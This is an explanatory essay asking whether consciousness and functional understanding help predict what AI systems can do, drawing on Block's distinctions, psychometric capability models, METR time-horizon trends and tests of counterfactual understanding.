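# Which notions of mind help to predict what AI systems will be able to do

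## What is being forecast, and what "understanding" and "consciousness" mean here

Someone who says that an AI system "does not really understand mathematics" may be making a forecast or a claim about minds. The forecast is that the system will fail on some problems, for example by getting stuck when they differ from those in its training, or by still giving the textbook answer after someone has changed a premise. The claim about minds is that nothing in the system grasps numbers the way a person does, however many problems it solves. An exam can refute only the forecast, because the claim about minds is consistent with a perfect score.

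Arguments about the future of AI often shift from one reading to the other, as when someone observes that a machine has no understanding, or no consciousness, and concludes that there are things it will never do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that Alan Turing kept the two matters apart in 1950, when he granted that consciousness is mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think.

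Most of the argument today concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge bodies of text to predict the next piece of text. Companies then train them further and connect them to tools. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) proposes asking which tasks such a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. That is good advice for describing an existing system. But a forecaster must make claims about tasks nobody has tried and systems nobody has built, and a fact about the system's mind might in principle help with those. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "understanding" and "consciousness" mean.

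### Capability, propensity and forecasts

A capability is something a system can do when someone sets it to the task. We measure it by success on tasks, which can be misleading. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. Kevin may have seen the same vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, his perfect score is a poor guide to how he will do with the next shipment.

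They say a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions (a suitable prompt, for instance), it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". Here "tried" means that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is aimed at the task, and it doesn't imply that the model has a will. One way to check this is to change the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the plus sign becomes the word "plus". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets the original question right, but it fails the check because its answer stays 57 when a number changes.

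So failure under one set of conditions does not show that a model lacks the capability. Lin cites a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) on which a language model with access to genomics databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A prediction about "what language models can do" is therefore hard to check unless it specifies which tools they can use.

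A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, draw the same line between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and the two also call for different mathematics. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, usually models a capability with a curve that only rises. In the version that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take as their starting point, the chance of success on a question is

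P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how steeply the curve climbs. When capability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more capability never hurts. More of a propensity often does. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely only while the propensity lies inside a band. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The $30 gamble is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both get the question wrong even if both can do the arithmetic.

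A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement about which tasks AI systems will be able to do, such as "By the end of 2028 some AI system will solve nine in ten problems from a competition held after its training ended, without human help." The claim "AI will never truly understand mathematics" doesn't count as a forecast until the speaker names a task whose completion would prove it wrong.

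### Experience, access and functional understanding

"Consciousness" has at least two meanings that matter here, and most of the later literature uses the names the philosopher Ned Block gave them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Block concedes that nobody can define it without circularity and that the best one can do is point to examples. Access consciousness is the availability of information in a system for reasoning, reporting and guiding action. Block gives reporting the least weight because he wants to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees.

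Block separates the two by starting from blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly, when an experimenter presses them, whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They do not use this information unprompted. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that he comes to know there is an X on his blind side without any visual experience of it. The superblindsighter could use the content of that perceptual state in reasoning and speech, but there would be nothing it is like to be in the state. The reverse case is more familiar. A person deep in conversation notices at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's reading, that person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

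Superblindsight apparently does not exist, but Block's argument requires only that it be conceivable. His paper criticizes several writers who reasoned that, because blindsight patients lack consciousness of what is on their blind side and cannot use the information in planning or reasoning, the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. But the patients lack access as well as (presumably) experience. Making information usable is obviously what access does, and these writers attributed that function to experience without argument. Block allows that the loss of experience might cause the loss of access, but that hypothesis needs support.

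It is easy to shift between these meanings when discussing machines, too. Someone might argue that an AI system is not conscious and so will never plan well. If "conscious" means access, the conclusion more or less follows, but the premise is doubtful. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, think AI systems may already have some access consciousness, since they seem able to report on some of their internal states and to control them to a degree. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, goes further and says that something like access trivially exists wherever the result of one computation feeds into another, a much weaker standard than Block's. If "conscious" means experience, the premise may well be true, but the conclusion then needs an argument that experience is necessary for planning.

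Functional understanding is understanding defined by abilities, with no claim about experience. Lin describes it roughly as the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and says current models have a substantial amount of it in bounded domains but lack the embodied, experiential kind. Functional understanding consists mostly of counterfactual competence, the ability to say correctly what would happen if things were different, and explanatory competence, the ability to say correctly why something is so and to use the reason in new cases.

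The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational illustrates both. A student with counterfactual competence can say that the proof fails if 4 replaces 2, as it should, since the square root of 4 is a whole number. A student with explanatory competence can identify the step that fails (a square can be divisible by 4 when the number squared is not) and see that the step is sound for 3, 5 and every other prime. An examiner can test all of this. Functional understanding does not include the further, "genuine" understanding that some people will say a machine could pass these tests without having. Harding and Sharadin accept that genuine understanding of meaning, as opposed to sensitivity to which words occur together, may be a capability that no behavioural test can pick out.

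This report refers repeatedly to two views about which systems can be conscious. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. If it is true, a digital computer could be conscious, because the material that carries out the computation does not matter. Biological naturalism, in the form that Seth defends, is the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. John Searle, an earlier defender, compared a simulated brain to a simulated stomach, which does not digest anything.

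Neither position contains a capability forecast. A biological naturalist can expect machines to outdo every living mathematician without feeling anything. For Seth, intelligence is about what a system can do, while consciousness is, at least primarily, about something else. He adds that the two, though conceptually distinct, do not seem to be independent in practice, and that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. A forecaster needs a way to tell when such a link would affect a system's capabilities.

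### When a property bears on a forecast

Let S be success on a particular task, E the evidence a forecaster already has, and M some further property of the system, such as being conscious or having passed a certain test. M bears on the forecast only if

P(S | E, M) ≠ P(S | E)

that is, only if the chance of success given the evidence and the property together differs from the chance given the evidence alone. When the two are equal, the evidence screens off the property: learning it no longer changes the forecast.

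Here is an example with invented numbers. A system's benchmark score gives it a 70% chance of success on a new task. The forecaster then runs a second test, made of familiar problems with altered premises. A pass raises the chance to 85%, a fail lowers it to 40%, and two thirds of systems with this score pass. The average does not move:

2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.70

The average forecast stays at 70% because that figure already averaged over systems that would pass the second test and systems that would fail it. The second test still improves the forecast for each group, even when the score is already known, because it lets the forecaster tell the two groups apart. Someone who answers 70% for every such system has an average squared error of 0.21, while someone who answers 85% or 40% depending on the second test has an average squared error of 0.165.

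Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether a language model's propensities help predict its performance. They trained one classifier to predict from a question's cognitive demands whether the model would answer correctly, and compared it with another that also used the model's estimated propensities. They report that the addition made a difference on benchmarks such as TimeQA and MentalQA, where half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. The propensity that mattered most was the tendency to answer without knowing, since a system that always answers will do badly on those questions however well it reads. The same propensity is irrelevant to many other tasks, so whether a property helps prediction has to be tested for each task.

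Now suppose someone tells the forecaster in the invented example that the system is conscious. If conscious and non-conscious systems with this benchmark score both succeed 70% of the time, the forecast stays at 70% and the score screens off consciousness. Whether their success rates are equal is a factual question that the definition of phenomenal consciousness doesn't settle. The rates would differ if, as some theories propose, experience affects performance in ways the score doesn't capture.

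Consciousness may be correlated with intelligence in animals and still be screened off by observed behavior, meaning that it adds nothing to a forecast once the behavior is known. VanRullen observes that people feel that more intelligent species have richer inner lives, that this may be true in biology, and that people extend it to AI by analogy. If this is true of animals, a person who knows only that an unfamiliar animal is conscious has a reason to expect more of it, for instance that it will find its way around a fence to reach food. Once that person has watched the animal get around forty different fences, learning that it is conscious may not improve the forecast for the forty-first, even though the correlation still holds. Forecasters who study an existing AI system are usually in this second position, because they have a long record of test results before anyone asks whether the system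 has experiences.

Their position is weaker for systems that do not exist yet, because nobody has scores for those. Chandaria and colleagues hold that consciousness and intelligence do not logically have to go together, but may do so in fact if the architectures that make a system general also give rise to experience. Even then, a forecaster who knew that a future system had the right architecture would learn nothing more about its abilities from hearing that it was conscious, unless the experience itself contributed to performance.

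Consciousness is also hard to establish. When Chandaria and colleagues ran illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories and readings of the evidence they used. They warn against treating that spread as an empirical range. Forecasters can make little practical use of a property whose probability nobody can establish to within two orders of magnitude, even if it affects performance. Understanding is easier to test, since anyone can give a system a problem with an altered premise.

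Three views of forecasting differ on what a forecaster needs to know beyond a system's test results. The first is that good test results are enough, and facts about minds add nothing to them. The second is that functional understanding predicts performance, so tests of counterfactual and explanatory competence distinguish systems with the same scores. The third is that machines without consciousness or real understanding will reach a limit that their present scores do not reveal. This view often draws on Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding them.

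## The view that measured performance is all a forecaster needs

The weaker version of the claim that test results are enough is that a forecaster can ignore consciousness. The stronger version is that a forecaster can ignore every notion of mind, including understanding, and work only from the record of which tasks AI systems have completed and when. Someone can accept the weaker version and still think that tests of understanding improve a forecast.

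### Capability without consciousness

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that nobody could agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, by this standard, nobody can be sure that a machine or another person thinks without being that machine or person. He called this the solipsist view, and said that it may be the most logical view to hold but makes it difficult to communicate ideas. He thought that most of Jefferson's supporters would give up the objection rather than become solipsists if they met a machine that could answer an examiner's questions about the wording of its sonnet.

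Turing's reply is about what entitles anyone to say that a machine thinks, and it doesn't show that a machine without feelings could write a good sonnet. In the passage Turing quotes, Jefferson didn't deny that one could; he complained that such a sonnet would not count. But whether machines will write sonnets that readers admire is a question readers can settle without knowing what the machine felt, if it felt anything.

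Later writers on advanced AI built this separation into their definitions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and leaves open whether it would have experiences. Performance alone therefore determines whether a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by some date is correct. The definition doesn't show that superintelligence is possible without experience. In a 2024 essay, which VanRullen quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that it is "not clear" that consciousness is necessary for AI that matches humans in every domain, or for AI that far exceeds them, and that the capabilities and intentions of such systems will matter most for the danger they pose. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on people who think machines need consciousness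 to get that far, and until they produce an argument, a forecaster has no reason to assume that a lack of consciousness will limit what AI can do.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom VanRullen also quotes, uses an example to make a bolder claim. Suppose an analyst studies a program's code and finds that running it will destroy the human race. Russell thinks the analyst's prediction should not change if someone then adds that the running code also creates a form of machine consciousness.

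He is right, but partly because the example assumes a complete analysis of the program. Such an analysis already accounts for everything in the program that affects what it will do, including whatever produces experience, if that has any effect. Knowing whether the program is conscious would then add nothing to the prediction, but the same is true of knowing whether it understands, remembers or can plan. Nobody can analyze a large language model that thoroughly. Forecasters usually have a few hundred test results, and a property that adds nothing to a complete analysis might still improve a forecast based on those results.

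VanRullen treats intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as separate from consciousness. VanRullen argues that, to a first approximation, the danger an AI system poses to humanity rises with its intelligence and does not change with its consciousness. VanRullen then imagines making an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. The result would be a conscious entity with the intelligence of a cockroach, a mouse or possibly a parrot, and it is hard to see why anyone should fear it more than before.

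This thought experiment shows that consciousness is not sufficient for capability, but it can't show that consciousness is unnecessary, because it assumes that intelligence stays fixed. A more informative experiment would be to make a system more and more capable without making it conscious, and see whether progress stops. VanRullen allows that it might, and calls this possibility "conscious supremacy".

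VanRullen's comparison with the cockroach and the mouse dates from November 2025, when he first posted the paper. He kept the low rating of current AI in the version of May 2026, though he describes the positions on his graph as illustrations rather than measurements and admits that the comparison with animals is misleading in some ways. He rates current AI low because he thinks it still generalizes poorly beyond its training, and that scores rise because the training has spread to cover more of what the benchmarks test. Yet *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. In November, when the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, it rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", whereas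 models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar" (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

The rating looks much too low as a description of what systems can now do, but the diagnosis behind it may still be correct. VanRullen writes that training a system on all conceivable tasks no longer seems quite out of reach, and a system trained that way would be extremely capable even if it generalized badly. The two-axes argument holds either way, because it doesn't depend on where today's systems fall on the intelligence axis.

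Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to arguing that consciousness is unnecessary in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from analogous structures, which are traits that do the same job in different animals but have different anatomical origins. For example, mammals break up food with teeth, while birds use swallowed stones in a gizzard. Similarly, a robot arm can work without the blood that a human arm needs. So even if experience does something important in human thinking, a machine may do the same job in another way.

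This is probably the best argument for ignoring consciousness, because Yudkowsky and Soares concede so much to the other side. They accept that feeling one's thoughts may be part of how people reflect on their own reasoning, and that such reflection may be an important part of human intelligence. They doubt only that such reflection requires feeling. Still, the argument generalizes from cases, and some problems have had only one working solution. Everything people have put into orbit, for example, has gone up on a rocket. Whether thinking can be done in several ways, like making light, or in only one, like reaching orbit so far, is a factual question.

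Some systems also solve problems without apparent experience. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the chess computer Deep Blue, slime molds that solve mazes, and the stock market, whose prices predict companies' fortunes over short periods better than any person can. Rieck's *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)* adds ant colonies, which find paths although each ant can process very little information. If these systems feel nothing, then many specific tasks don't require feeling. But these tasks are narrow, and a forecaster who wants to know about general intelligence needs broader evidence.

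For that, Yudkowsky and Soares turn to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. In one form of the definition, AIXI always follows the plan π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q)

The sum runs over every computer program q that would have produced the observations AIXI has made so far, so each program is a hypothesis about AIXI's surroundings. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. R(π, q) is the total reward that the plan π would collect by a fixed end time if q correctly described the surroundings. AIXI therefore gives the most weight to the simplest explanations of what it has observed and plans accordingly.

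No term in this formula stands for experience, yet a machine that computed it would predict and plan far better than any person in a huge range of environments. This shows that prediction and planning do not, in principle, require consciousness. It shows very little about machines that anyone could build, because computing the sum would take infinite computation. The formula also has no term for forming concepts or noticing analogies. A reasoner with unlimited computation can try every possibility instead, but it would be rash to conclude from this that a real machine can manage without concepts. Experience could likewise be useful or even essential to a machine with limited computation, even if a machine with infinite computation would not need it.

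Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of this point. They write that if superhuman planning in the real world requires consciousness, the requirement must come from some subtler aspect of thought that AIXI leaves out. They add in a note that if running the right computation is enough for consciousness, then AIXI's hypotheses, some of which amount to whole simulated universes, would contain conscious observers. Those observers would not be steering AIXI, but their presence would make it a slightly less clear example of planning without consciousness.

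So ignoring consciousness is a strong default, though not one that has been proven right. Evidence that experience does something in humans would not be enough to overturn it. Someone would also have to show that no other mechanism could do the same thing with a feasible amount of resources.

### Forecasting from results alone

A forecaster might measure what a system can do without asking whether it understands. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence by a system's capabilities, not its processes. A system can therefore qualify without being conscious and without thinking or understanding in a humanlike way. It is rated "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

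This is a rule for classifying systems, and a forecaster also needs a way to predict which systems will exist. That usually means finding a trend and extending it. The best-known trends in language modeling are scaling laws, which relate the resources that go into training to the error of the finished model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error in predicting the next piece of text, called the loss, falls as a power of the computation C that goes into training, provided that the size of the model and the amount of data grow to match:

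loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computation thus multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A company can fit the curve to small, cheap models and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. But the law does not give the loss at which a model will begin to write working programs, so someone who wants to predict which tasks a model can do needs a trend in performance on those tasks.

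Ordinary benchmark scores don't provide a good trend to extrapolate. A test is informative only while systems get some of it right and some of it wrong, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody has yet built the tests that would challenge the AI systems of 2035. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, has called this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

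*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, though for some tasks it relies on estimates. It then gives the AI system tools, runs it on each task six times, and fits the results to the rising curve that psychometrics uses for capabilities, with the logarithm of the system's horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the system works on it. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

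The horizons of the best systems have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If the horizon is H₀ at the start and doubles every D days, then after t days it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic had released in late November 2025. That was about 13 months before the end of 2026. The right value of D is less obvious, because it depends on which years one looks at. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from five hours, the three figures give quite different forecasts:

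| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.3 times | 18 hours |
| 185 days | 3.9 times | 22 hours |
| 135 days | 6.5 times | 38 hours |

Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. This is a capability forecast in the full sense, and it contains no claim about what goes on inside the system. (By March Cotra thought it much too low, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.)

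Later estimates have had increasingly wide error bars. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had solved most of the long tasks at least once, leaving few that could be used to find where it begins to fail. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The slope of the trend is better established. The original estimate was a doubling every seven months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, shortened this to about 4.3 months for the period since 2023. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that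 some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

### How reliable the trend is

Many errors in the individual time horizons barely change the doubling time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that halves every horizon lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

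An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 4.3 months per doubling it would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months, which is tolerable for most purposes. The slope of the trend could also be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

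Doubling a time horizon is harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When horizons double quickly, the reason may be that difficulty barely rises over that range, rather than that progress has sped up.

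Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can usually rank systems, but that none has a scale on which equal steps always mean equal improvements. Without such a scale, he argues, nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". To predict that some system will complete a given task by a given date, a forecaster needs only a stable relation between dates and completed tasks, whatever the units. But for tasks longer than any that METR has tested, the forecaster must assume that the relation holds on a part of the scale that nobody has examined.

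The pace can also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 on the grounds that the recent speed came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries tasks and gets rewards for success), which could not continue once it took up a sizable share of computing budgets. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities inside Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The investigators think AI systems' own contribution to research is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued, but the public version of their report omits their reasons for thinking so.

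If each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next, a formula with a fixed doubling time will give dates that are too late. To correct the formula, a forecaster has to learn more about computing budgets and about how much of the research is now done by AI systems, but still needs no notion of mind.

### Which new tasks are like the old ones

The hardest problem for this kind of forecasting is that a trend supports predictions only about tasks similar to those it was measured on. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a computer can score the result. In much paid work, by contrast, people rely on context, such as what a colleague told them last month, and nobody can say exactly what would count as success.

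METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

Data from AI companies suggest that the gap is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside the companies. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The contrast is starker for the best models of September 2026, for which Naam reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes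 at Google.

These ratios probably overstate the difference. METR did not measure the longer horizons directly; Naam converted them from an index that combines many benchmarks. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no system could reach 80% at any length. Even a much smaller ratio would matter to anyone planning around METR's chart, though, and other tests on real work also suggest a difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of capabilities.

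A plausible explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Companies have therefore been able to train their systems hardest on the tasks that are also easiest to put in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, even though the newest models had improved at designing them. Newsroom America reports that researchers disagree about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

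Forecasters face the same question about task length. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra suspects many long software projects are partly like this. If a six-month project is a bundle of two-week tasks, then a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage projects of any size, with some copies assigning work to others. But if the people on the project need an understanding of the whole that no written plan captures, the system may get stuck. Cotra thinks splitting up the work probably won't fully succeed, partly because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. Forecasters can't use results on shorter tasks to tell which possibility is right unless they first judge how similar the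 long tasks are to the shorter ones.

A forecaster who wants to rely on results alone can reasonably propose measuring more. If messiness lowers success, they can score each task for messiness and include the score when fitting the curve, and do the same for whether a computer can check the answer. This improves forecasts, but somebody had to notice that messiness matters before anyone could score it. And when a task is new in several ways at once, somebody has to decide which measured tasks it most resembles.

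METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, give an idea of how much a forecaster misses by looking only at human working time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knows only the length of these tasks will give each one roughly a 50% chance of success, for an average squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who could tell the three groups apart would be certain about two of them and say 50% only for the mixed group, which cuts the error to about 0.08. The groups may differ simply in how closely their tasks resemble ones from GPT-5's training. Or a familiar procedure may be enough for some tasks, while others require the system to work out what would happen if it changed something. In that case, a test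 of understanding would help to tell the groups apart.

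## The view that understanding, defined by what a system can do with it, predicts performance

A teacher may give a pupil a familiar proof with one premise changed, hoping the result will help predict how the pupil will do on problems that were not in the book. People who think functional understanding predicts performance apply the same reasoning to machines.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

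Much of the philosophy behind this view is about explanation. James Woodward argued in 2003 that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who can explain why a houseplant died should be able to say whether it would have survived with half the water. If they can't, they have probably learned little more than a phrase such as "root rot".

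Alison Hills sets a similar requirement for understanding reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts her example of someone who believes that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. A person can accept this on someone else's word and still only vaguely grasp how the two claims are connected. Hills thinks that understanding also requires "cognitive control" over the connection, a set of abilities that includes giving the explanation, drawing conclusions from it and doing the same in similar cases. Someone with that control could say whether the reason still applies when the money would go to a wealthy university.

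The philosopher of science Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who finds the theory of gases intelligible knows at once that pressure will build up in a sealed can on a fire, and needs an equation only to work out how much. On de Regt's account, people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a scientist who can reason about a model in this way can also predict how the thing it represents would behave in circumstances that have not arisen.

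De Regt also separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter takes off but are badly wrong. So even in humans, the feeling is a poor guide to what they can explain.

Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities go beyond ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires an ability, because a person who knows it would have noticed if the light had been green. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute, since abilities that predict success are useful whether or not they count as ordinary knowledge.

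Christoph Kelp raises a deeper objection, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. He imagines an agent that knows every fact, including which conclusions follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. If this agent understands everything, understanding can't consist in the ability to manipulate ideas. Kelp may be right about what "understanding" means, but his agent would never finish an exam or complete a task. Its kind of understanding would be no use to forecasters, so they have good reason to keep defining understanding by abilities.

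In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt (2024), turn these ideas into a test. They grade an agent's understanding of a phenomenon by how completely the agent represents it, how well the agent explains it, and how many correct conclusions the agent can draw about what would happen under other conditions. They measure these with what-questions ("What is the charge of the electron?"), why-questions ("Why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate?") and what-if questions. An agent's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly, with some weighted more than others. The answers should be hard to look up.

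They distinguish two kinds of what-if question, using the example of a weight bobbing on a spring. One kind changes a quantity in the theory, such as the stiffness of the spring. A student who has memorised the formula for the period, 2π√(m/k), can work out that a spring four times as stiff halves the time per bounce. The other kind changes something outside the formula, as when the spring breaks. To answer that kind, the student must know what the formula describes and when it stops applying.

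Barman and colleagues consider using only what-if questions, since anyone who can answer them should also be able to answer why-questions. They keep all three kinds of question because an agent that can explain but can't yet reason about altered conditions is further along than one that can do neither, yet both would score zero on a test of what-if questions alone. Their choice is sensible for forecasting because a forecaster wants to know how close a system is to gaining an ability, as well as whether the system already has it.

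They also argue that consciousness and human-like mechanisms should not count in the assessment. Teachers grade students without inspecting their brains, and it is unclear why a different mechanism could not produce the same understanding. This makes the test fair to machines, but the view could be criticized as circular. If understanding is the ability to answer certain questions, then saying that understanding predicts performance might mean only that performance predicts performance.

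The claim is not trivial as long as the tasks being predicted differ from the questions used to test understanding. For example, it might predict that systems that can say what happens when the spring breaks will also be better at designing suspension for a new truck, which could easily be false. The prediction is true only if systems with some of the abilities in Hills's cluster tend to have the others. People with some of these abilities mostly do have the others, which is why oral exams are informative, but experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of machines.

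The right questions also depend on the task. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, de Jong and De Haro (2025) give the example of a taxi driver, who may understand a car well enough to drive it but not know what to do when it breaks down. They therefore propose different sets of what-if questions for people who operate a device, people who design one and people who look for new uses for it. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will design better lasers would learn little from a system's answers about how to switch one on. No standard test exists either. According to Middlebrooks in *Does AI understand what it produces?*, de Regt was still exploring in November 2025 how a common measure for humans and machines might work.

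### Two systems with the same score

In a 1981 paper, Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation without working anything out. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever the human types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It can pass for an intelligent speaker, but in Block's view all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

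Block was arguing about what intelligence is, but a smaller version of his machine shows why the argument matters to forecasters. Suppose one program stores the answers to 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, while another program adds. If a test draws only on those 1,000 sums, both score 100%. But there are 810,000 such sums, so on one picked at random the first program has the answer about once in 810 tries, while the second is always right. A forecaster could tell the programs apart by asking how they work or by testing them on a few sums outside the stored 1,000.

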